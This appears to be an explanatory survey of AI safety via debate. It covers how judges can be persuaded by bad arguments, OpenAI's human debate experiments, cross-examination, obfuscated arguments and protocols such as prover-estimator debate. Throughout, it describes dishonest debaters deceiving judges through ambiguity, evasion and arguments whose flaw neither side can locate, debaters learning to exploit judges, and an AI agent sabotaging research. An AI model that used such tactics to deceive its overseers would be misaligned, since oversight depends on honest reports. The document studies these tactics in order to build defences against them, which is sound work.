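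Debate fails completely if judges go on believing bad objections after hearing them answered. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers the possibility that every argument, even a sound one, has a "pseudo-defeater", an objection that is wrong but convinces the judge. Whoever speaks last could then win. To discourage this, the post proposes giving each speech 1 point for a convincing refutation and deducting 2 if it is refuted. Under those scores, trying to expose a lie raises a debater's expected score only if the attempt is more than twice as likely to succeed as the liar's false answer to it. The author later conceded that if a dishonest debater can keep arguing forever, a human judge cannot tell whether the debaters have settled into honesty or dishonesty.

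### Epistemic learned helplessness

A person who cannot resist skilled arguments may do better to ignore them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and finding it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. This went on for several more rounds, and each time he agreed with whichever side he had read last.

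Alexander escaped by reading other fringe historians. Several were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories were incompatible. Noah's Flood could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He decided to believe archaeology professors and not to change his mind about ancient history, even when he could not answer an argument. He calls this the correct Bayesian policy for someone who knows that false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones.

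The incompatible theories gave him a way to estimate his own likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a true theory convinces the reader divided by the chance that a false one does. Normally a reader can't estimate the second chance without knowing which theories are false. But at least three of four incompatible theories must be false, so a reader convinced by all four has learned that false theories of this kind are usually convincing. If a false theory has a 90% chance of convincing him, the ratio is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, because the chance for a true theory can't exceed 1. Finding a theory convincing would then raise its probability from 1% to at most about 1.1%.

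Four theories are a small sample, and the estimate covers only talented advocates in a field the reader doesn't know. Alexander limits his policy in roughly this way and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. Someone who applied the policy more widely would ignore useful evidence. Five independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would together raise a probability of 20% to about 65%, but that person would stay at 20%.

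People who ignore arguments to avoid being misled also keep the errors they started with, or those of the people they defer to. Alexander points out that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He thinks people without this defence are more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, but are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

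People may not notice when they need the defence. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model. In one experiment, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of (95% on average). Among students who were not told the right answers along the way, the model succeeded 48% of the time when it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations and 38% of the time when it had been right in all four, a difference that was not statistically significant.

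Students who did learn the right answer after each conversation gave in to the model that had been wrong before only 21% of the time. But they gave in to the model that had been right before 67% of the time, even though it was now arguing for a false answer. The feedback seems to have taught them which model to trust, which is less useful than learning to recognise a bad argument.

Learned helplessness may protect an individual, but it would make a judge useless for debate training. A judge who ignores the arguments can only repeat what they already believed, so the debaters' reward contains no further information about the truth.

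### Searching for the most convincing argument

In a comment under Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, gives a more general reason to expect judges to fail. He imagines an AI system that produces sentences, which a person rates from 1 to 100 for how good and useful they seem. To beat a human writer, the system must search harder than a human would for sentences that get high ratings. Yudkowsky argues that people evolved to resist persuasion by other humans, and he expects their judgement to fail under a much more intense search.

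He draws an analogy to early search engines, which ranked pages by how often they contained a word. This worked at first because pages that often mentioned omelettes tended to have omelette recipes. Then spammers began filling sales pages with the word. The correlation had held among the pages people happened to write, but not among all the pages someone could write to exploit it.

Yudkowsky also gives a statistical version. Let *V* be the true quality of an item, *D* the error in judging it, and *U* = *V* + *D* how good it looks. If *V* and *D* are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an item that looks as good as *u* is

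*u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*D*))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If both variances are 1, an item that looks like a 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the error has a variance of 10, an item that looks like an 11 has an expected quality of only 1. It is still better than average, so selection does some good here. The greater danger comes when judgement is much less reliable for some kinds of item than for others, because selecting for *U* then favours the kinds that people judge worst.

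The same reasoning applies to the two sides of a debate. Suppose each argument is scored by how convincing it is. Arguments for a true claim have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and arguments for a false claim have an average score of 0. Each side writes many arguments and uses the most convincing one. The table gives the average score of the chosen argument.

| Candidates per side | Best for the true claim | Best for the false claim, same spread | Best for the false claim, 1.5 times the spread |
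|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

When both sides' arguments have equal spreads, searching through more candidates helps the true side. The gap between the two sides' best arguments stays at 1 on average, but the best of many candidates varies less than a single candidate does, so the true side wins about 95% of the time with 100 candidates each, up from 76% with one. When the false side has the wider spread, it catches up at around 27 candidates each. With 1,000 each, the true side wins only about one time in six, even though its average argument is still more convincing.

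So the selection argument needs more than a powerful search. It also needs the most convincing false arguments to be unusually convincing compared with the average false argument. Sceptics might expect this because a liar, unlike an honest speaker, can invent whatever suits the judge. But *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* points out that a debater with the right answer can use misleading arguments too. The arguments for each answer might then vary by a similar amount in how convincing they are, and the right answer could keep winning for bad reasons.

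Khan and colleagues used a small version of this search to make their debaters more persuasive. They generated several arguments and kept the best, and judges still became more accurate. But GPT-4 Turbo's gain in persuasiveness levelled off after 16 candidates, and the true side would still be slightly ahead at that point in the table's wider-spread case. Reinforcement learning can search much further. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) suggests that it could produce arguments that exploit weaknesses in people's vigilance in ways the developers cannot understand.

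Yudkowsky's imagined system has no opponent, so his argument applies most directly to a single adviser. Ngo largely accepted the argument and gave it as a reason to value debate, which he hopes will let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He expects debate to fail eventually too, but hopes it will first help researchers find a better way to align AI. He says he has no strong intuition about whether that hope is justified. Another commenter, William_S, thought the problem would not arise if the system could only offer single steps of a mathematical proof and the judge checked each one separately.

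### Measurements that would decide it

Ngo and Yudkowsky agree that judges become unreliable under enough pressure from debaters. How much pressure it takes is an empirical question that depends on the judge and the kind of training.

The most direct test is to increase the debaters' search or training and measure how the judge's accuracy changes. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines this accuracy using debates in which a debater faces a copy of itself. The sceptical view predicts that accuracy will eventually fall, perhaps after rising for a while, so a good result after a little training is weak evidence against it. If training also improves the judge, the experiment no longer measures how well a fixed judge withstands stronger debaters.

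Researchers would also need to compare the best arguments on each side. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), two people rated arguments for correct answers higher on average than arguments for incorrect ones, but the average over all arguments was above 7 out of 10. These averages don't show whether the best false arguments would be more persuasive than the best true ones in a search over more arguments.

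Elasky and colleagues reviewed judges' mistakes in 20 experimental conditions, and in 14 of them at least 70% of the mistakes involved endorsing a wrong answer. If that share grows as debaters train, the debaters are probably learning to exploit the judge. To test the length argument, experimenters could vary how many steps a true answer needs and count how often judges accept a bad objection after hearing the reply to it. They could then replace the assumed 95% with a measured figure.

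All of these tests need questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions that supervisors cannot answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports encouraging results on mathematics problems, but warns that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions. Forecasting questions would be a useful intermediate case, because nobody knows the answer during the debate and researchers can score the judges once the outcome is known.

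## The view that judges should be trusted only on small, checkable steps

Some researchers agree with the sceptics that a judge's overall impression of two cases is a poor guide to which is right, but still expect people to judge well when the question is small enough. They want a debate to end in such a question, so that the judge never has to weigh everything at once. The people whom Liu and colleagues swayed with jargon and padding had to read six speeches and then name a culprit. They would probably have been harder to sway about whether a particular sentence appears in the story.

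This works only if someone can break a hard question into small ones without losing anything important, and if people answer the small ones correctly.

### Breaking a question down

In iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives them to copies of the model in training, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to predict that answer. At first its replies are random, so it learns only from questions that the person can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to help with slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of that person. Nobody earns a reward for persuading anyone, but a wrong reply to a subquestion can end up in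 the final answer if the person doesn't notice it.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of right answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so, as they acknowledge, the experiments don't test whether people can split interesting real questions.

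Recursive debate also splits a claim into smaller ones, but follows only one branch, down to a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The replies come from debaters defending a side, whereas in amplification they come from copies of the model that aren't arguing for a particular answer.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI system, Alice, that has written a social-science paper, and another, Bob, that looks for faults in it. Here is a simplified version with an extra level at the top:

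| Level | Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The paper's main finding is sound | The data, the code and the statistical assumption are all sound |
| 2 | The statistical assumption is justified | Most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it |
| 3 | One particular published paper supports it | The judge reads that paper |

In amplification, the person would ask a copy of the model whether the assumption is justified. The copy would have learned to answer such questions from cases where the person combined answers about individual papers.

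In a debate, Alice might claim that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. Bob doesn't have to check them all. If most papers do not support it, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of finding an error, and ten independent picks would find at least one about 95% of the time. The judge reads only the paper in dispute.

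If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, a single error could change the result, and checking one at random might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Li and colleagues therefore have Alice lose if Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. They consider this a natural restriction on arguments that rely on imprecise human judgement. But it excludes some sound arguments, such as a correct thousand-step proof that would fail if any one step were wrong. Other debate methods have trouble with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can feasibly locate the error.

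### What went wrong in OpenAI's debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, explain that they wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

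The early debates were free exchanges of short statements. They did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters could avoid the weak parts of their argument. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and asked a question of its own. Judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer.

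Dishonest debaters also often broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but, within that framework, led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they had to attack such a case than when they presented their own. The team therefore had both sides present a case at the same time and then object to each other's.

They also made the debates recursive. Each side supported its position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters. One disputed objection then became the subject of the next round, and the verdict on the last round settled the whole debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

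Ambiguous terms became a serious problem because the debaters had so little room to explain anything. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, which does increase, or the volume of ice and trapped air together, which does not. The water would spill only if the total increased. When challenged, the dishonest debater could say the term meant the ice alone to defend the claim that displacement increased, then switch to the total to defend the claim that the water would spill. Pointing out the switch worked only some of the time.

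By this stage the team had given up statistical comparisons and was looking for failures. Its findings show that these tactics can defeat careful judges, but not how often they do.

### Cross-examination

The team's answer to ambiguity was to let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. In the iceberg debate, this would work as follows:

1. The dishonest debater makes the argument about displacement.
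2. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was just after making the argument. The copy knows nothing of what happened later, so it can't tell which step the honest debater plans to attack.
3. The honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air.
4. If the copy answers that it covers the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because the water need not spill when only that figure rises.
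5. If the copy answers that it covers both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes and does not sink.
6. The honest debater can put the same question to several fresh copies. If their answers conflict, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

The dishonest debater must therefore commit to a meaning before knowing which one will be useful. It could still refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, show the judge that its opponent was being evasive. But they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

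Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had to approximate the procedure, for example by replaying part of a debate once a debater had confirmed an answer. The procedure is much easier with language models. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the questioner runs the same model without the earlier messages of the debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the step as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking the opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

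Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) study a similar technique in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, in which the judge returns a model to a saved state between questions so that no answer can depend on the other questions. They warn that this guarantee fails if the model can use storage that the judge does not reset. An AI agent that keeps notes in a file might have such storage.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from problems in PSPACE to problems in NEXP, including some whose evidence is far too long for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues reported that it also seemed to help in practice, but they worried that it could make training unstable, because each debater has to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security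 Institute, more recent human experiments such as those of Michael and colleagues have not used cross-examination, and replicating its benefit is an open problem.

Cross-examination also helps less against a debater who misleads by selecting among true statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them to serve some other purpose. In their mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, a debater can bias each of its estimates slightly without affecting the verdict. Over many rounds, these biases can give the judge more and more information about a question the debaters weren't asked to settle.

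### How much the judge has to read

If a debate ends in one small question, the judge may not need to read most of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge must read with debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits, counted across the question and the debate, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly.

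Their main technique treats the problem as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, then reads three bits of Alice's work, which are the gate's output and its two inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, naming one of them takes log₂ *s* bits, so

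debate query complexity ≤ log₂ *s* + 3

The judge inspects 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates and 43 bits for one of a trillion. Doubling the size of the circuit doubles what Alice has to write but adds only one bit to what the judge reads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems a judge can settle with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the input's length. They infer that a judge needs only about 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem. That figure is roughly log₂ of a million, but the theorem allows some multiple of the logarithm, so 20 is better read as a rough scale than as a limit.

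The result is encouraging because the human time spent judging need not grow in step with the difficulty of the task. But the number of bits a judge reads doesn't measure human effort. Reading one gate takes no background knowledge, whereas a judge of the iceberg debate may need several earlier rounds to understand what "displacement" means. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when a debate depends on human value judgements.

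### Whether people answer the small questions correctly

When the judge checks only one step, a mistake on that step decides the debate, so a good opponent will look for a step the judge is likely to get wrong.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested how well people judge single steps. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against each step. Participants each judged one step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

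Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the best settings for combining judgements, accuracy reached 65% when participants saw quotations for and against the whole claim, and 69% when the argument also included smaller claims. The experiment was too small to show whether adding the smaller claims helped. Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, and the choice made a large difference. With the settings that gave 69%, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 10. With another reasonable choice of settings, it accepted 12 true claims and 8 false ones, a ratio of about 1.6.

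Participants often missed gaps in the evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but what excited the reviewer was the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could use only quotations, and couldn't use them to point out what was missing. These short steps were therefore not simple, and Ought suggested splitting them further and letting the opposing expert explain the objection.

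In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show how much can depend on such answers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. They argue that debate training could keep the agent's errors rare enough to prevent serious sabotage, provided several assumptions hold, including that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough.

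Buhl and colleagues describe debate as a shortcut for asking people to judge the end of every branch of the argument. If people are systematically wrong at those endpoints, a debate that works perfectly will give the same wrong result. They therefore worry less about random mistakes than about systematic error, which pushes judges in the same direction each time. Researchers could look for systematic error by comparing human judgements with known answers in mathematics, but people may err differently in other subjects.

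Asking people only about endpoints creates another risk. A debater could use a term in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. Cross-examination could catch this, but the debate method in the sketch does not include it. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

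### Tolerating a share of wrong answers

If people will always get some questions wrong, a debate could accept only conclusions that survive a few wrong answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that a result based on human judgement means little if changing a few answers would overturn it. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional slips, but not when most people make the same mistake.

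Chen and colleagues show that a judge may be able to check such a robust conclusion without a second debater. Suppose a conclusion would survive changes to 1% of the human answers behind it. To report a false conclusion, an AI system would then have to misreport more than 1% of those answers, and 300 random checks would expose it about 95% of the time. Guan and colleagues tested a more efficient version with a digit classifier in place of the human. The judge consulted the classifier about 76 times, while the largest computation would otherwise have required 67 million consultations. But the test counted the classifier's answers as correct by definition, and these methods can't detect mistakes in the human answers themselves.

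Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to deal with people's own errors in a UK AISI post from 2025. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. In symbols,

P(the human answer to *x* is wrong) ≤ ε

where *x* is a question drawn from some distribution μ. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may overwrite human answers as he likes, but only on a fraction ε of the questions in μ.

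If people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of questions, an honest Bob can use this allowance to correct every mistake, so Alice can't win with a false claim. But a dishonest Bob can use it to attack a true claim, so Alice needs an argument that still holds whatever he changes. Suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions, including the 99 about published papers, and ε is 1%. Bob can then overwrite ten answers. If people agree that 66 papers support the statistical assumption, he would have to overwrite 17 to remove the majority, so Alice wins. If they agree on only 50, he can remove it by overwriting one. Irving states the result for debaters with unlimited computing power and is less confident about limited ones.

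Bob has to decide in advance which answers to overwrite. Otherwise, he could wait to see which answer mattered and overwrite that one. Irving adapts cross-examination to prevent this. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, the judge asks Cliff whether to overwrite it and then resets him. Asking Cliff about random questions from μ shows whether he stays within the limit. Irving admits that Cliff would have to work out a great deal beforehand, which could be very hard.

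The protocol's protection depends on the choice of μ. If μ consists of the questions people normally meet, people could be wrong on only 1% of those questions while trained debaters steer nearly every debate into that 1%. This is a realistic worry, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Irving raises the objection himself and replies that developers can always watch trained debaters to find out which questions they steer toward. Developers could then define μ by those questions, so that steering would show up as a higher error rate. He concedes that a low error rate on those questions would still be an assumption.

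A broad μ also causes trouble for an honest Alice. A commenter under the post pointed out that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny share of all questions, in which case Bob could overwrite every answer she needs.

The commenter also asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving replied that developers could sometimes pay for more accurate answers, for example from teams of experts with plenty of time, and measure how often the ordinary answers differ. This would miss any mistake that the experts also make. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving says this option is not "amazing", and it gives no estimate of how often people are wrong. If the true error rate is higher than the chosen ε, an honest Bob will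 use up his allowance before he has corrected every mistake.

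## Can the honest side find the flaw in a long argument?

A debate can end on one small, checkable question only if someone knows which question to pick. When Alice overcounted the primes up to 64, Bob could count the primes in each half of the range himself and see which of her figures was wrong. The OpenAI team that staged debates between people found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that leaves an honest opponent with no such way to pick the question.

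### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know contains an error, though neither can feasibly find it. As Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020), the honest debater's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows a fast way to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that can show a number is composite without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and makes two claims:

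1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*, apart from itself.

At least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could always identify a false one could factor the number by asking about smaller and smaller ranges, so the honest debater has to guess. The dishonest debater can then split the chosen range in the same way, or make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that it has an error somewhere but that it is hard to say where.

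Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that an error in a proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so the failure to find one is stronger evidence that none exists. They were more worried about physics. As far as they could tell, every physics question they had been studying, including the one about the iceberg, allowed obfuscated arguments that looked no different from honest ones. According to a reply under the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

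Their recipe is fairly general. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a related claim *A* that neither side can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both *A* and that *A* implies *F*. Because *F* is false, exactly one of these assertions is wrong. Either *A* is false, or *A* is true and does not imply *F*. The debater can use more unsettled claims to split the two assertions into four, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions with a single error.

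### One error in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion needs all of them, and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false from other evidence, such as the quick test in the RSA example, but the honest debater doesn't know which step is wrong. The debate has to end on one step, which the judge checks perfectly. The honest debater can only pick that step at random, so on average the judge finds the error in one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the judge sees the honest debater attack a correct step and rules for the dishonest side.

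A sound argument always passes a check like this, and the flawed one passes 99.9% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 1/0.999, or about 1.001, so the judge learns almost nothing from it. Each additional step the judge checks adds only a little more evidence.

| Different steps checked at random | Chance that the flawed argument passes | Likelihood ratio in favour of "sound" |
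|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.001 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 500 | 50% | 2 |
| 900 | 10% | 10 |

The judge could instead rule against any long argument that the opponent says contains an error somewhere. This rule would defeat flawed arguments but also sound ones, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about a sound argument with 1,000 steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a few correct steps and an opponent who can't point to a mistake.

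Judges can't solve this problem by trusting only short arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics problems, and already had around 30 claims. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

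An honest expert also can't always just report how they know the answer. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may see the answer at once using concepts the judge lacks. The expert then has to argue from simpler principles the judge can follow, and that argument may look nothing like the expert's own reasoning. The concepts that led to the answer may not help the expert find an error in this longer argument.

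The PSPACE result avoided this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so they could always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with polynomial-time debaters, judges can trust debate only on problems in the class MA. MA is roughly NP with a judge who may make random checks, so it covers little more than a single system could establish by writing out a proof. Within that limit, they thought a judge could trust an argument short enough to check thoroughly, or one so robust that its conclusion would be false only if many steps were wrong.

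### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* deals with the problem by making Alice write everything out. In the basic version:

1. Alice writes down every step of her reasoning. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob reads all of it and either accepts it or names one step that is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, consulting a person at most once.

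In the 1,000-step example, Bob checks all 1,000 steps himself and names the bad one. He can do this because each step is simple enough for a person to judge, and he can predict what a person would say. The honest side wins with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

People don't always agree, so a fuller version has Alice predict probabilities. In the paper's example, she reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

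Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times the largest error in any single prediction. The number of human answers that the judge needs grows with *K*². If every step matters, *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the method then doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed. That number is "constant" only in that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument when *K* stays fixed. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need millions of answers about the disputed step even if *K* were 1.

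A more basic limitation is that Alice may not be able to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about follow-up work, considers a model that has learned shortcuts people can't follow. If the model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 steps, the full explanation has a million steps.

Recursive debate seems to avoid most of that work, but it still allows obfuscated arguments. Alice lists her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she explains only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. Bob has to know which step is wrong without seeing the explanations, and Alice can fill her list with claims that neither of them can settle.

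One proposal in the post is to let Bob show that Alice can't answer the kind of question she claims to have answered. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own choosing, so that only he knows the factors, and ask a fresh copy of Alice which range contains one. This works only if Alice can't tell the test question from a real one and Bob can make up a question of the right kind whose answer he knows. In another example from the post, based on a cryptographic puzzle, making up even one such question is too hard. In a reply to a comment, one of the researchers said they did not know how to make the idea work in general, but did have a different protocol with better properties.

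### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
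2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice earns a reward if these new numbers differ from his earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
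6. At the end, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true, and Alice wins or loses according to how far off Bob was and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, then splitting one of those into ten, and then one of those into ten. The full argument has 1,000 endpoints, and again exactly one is wrong and nobody knows which. Bob says the main claim is false, but each of the first ten subclaims is 90% likely to be true. He gives the next ten 99% each and the last ten 99.9% each.

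Alice picks an endpoint and says 99.9% is too low. In 999 of 1,000 debates, the judge finds the endpoint is true, and she gains 0.001 each time. In the remaining debate it is false, and she loses 0.999. Her gains and losses cancel, as they would if she had said the number was too high. Under the older rules, she would have won 999 of the debates with the same argument.

Bob's numbers were exactly right in this example, but they don't have to be, as long as Alice can't tell, on average, where they are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a large, tangled program but can still say that it probably has one and ask for more tests.

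However, Bob can use the same numbers dishonestly. Suppose all 1,000 endpoints are true, and Bob says the main claim is false while giving each endpoint a 99.9% probability of being true. An honest Alice says that probability is too low and always gains 0.001 points, which is only 0.001 more than a dishonest Alice gets. Detecting that difference in training would take about a thousand debates, which is no better than checking endpoints at random.

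### Stable and unstable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to use a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims can't do much damage to the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong,

P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means a stable argument. Here are three arguments, each of which splits a true claim into nine subclaims:

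| How the claim depends on the subclaims | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority must be true, and eight are | 4 of the 8 | 2 | 8 |
| A majority must be true, and five are | 1 of the 5 | 5 | 125 |
| All must be true, and nine are | 1 of the 9 | 9 | 729 |

Suppose Bob wants to say that the claim is certainly false without being far wrong about any one subclaim. If the claim needs all nine subclaims to be true, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each an 8/9 chance of being true, so he is wrong by only 11 percentage points on any true subclaim. If the claim needs only a majority and eight subclaims are true, he has to say that at least four of those eight are false. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he can give each at most a 50% chance, and Alice can pick one on which he is wrong by at least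 50 points.

After three levels of splitting, shown in the last column, Bob's error at the endpoint is still at least 1/8 in the stable argument. In the argument that needs every subclaim, it can be as small as 1/729, and that whole argument has only 729 endpoints. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, so that an honest Alice wins more when Bob's error finally shows than she lost in the earlier rounds.

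The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness**, meaning that true claims can win. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she earns at least a certain minimum, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness**, meaning that false claims can't. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only somewhat more computing than she does and keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers earn. This holds even if her argument is unstable.

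Alice will therefore answer nearly every question correctly if training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other gives the best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to find a good reply.

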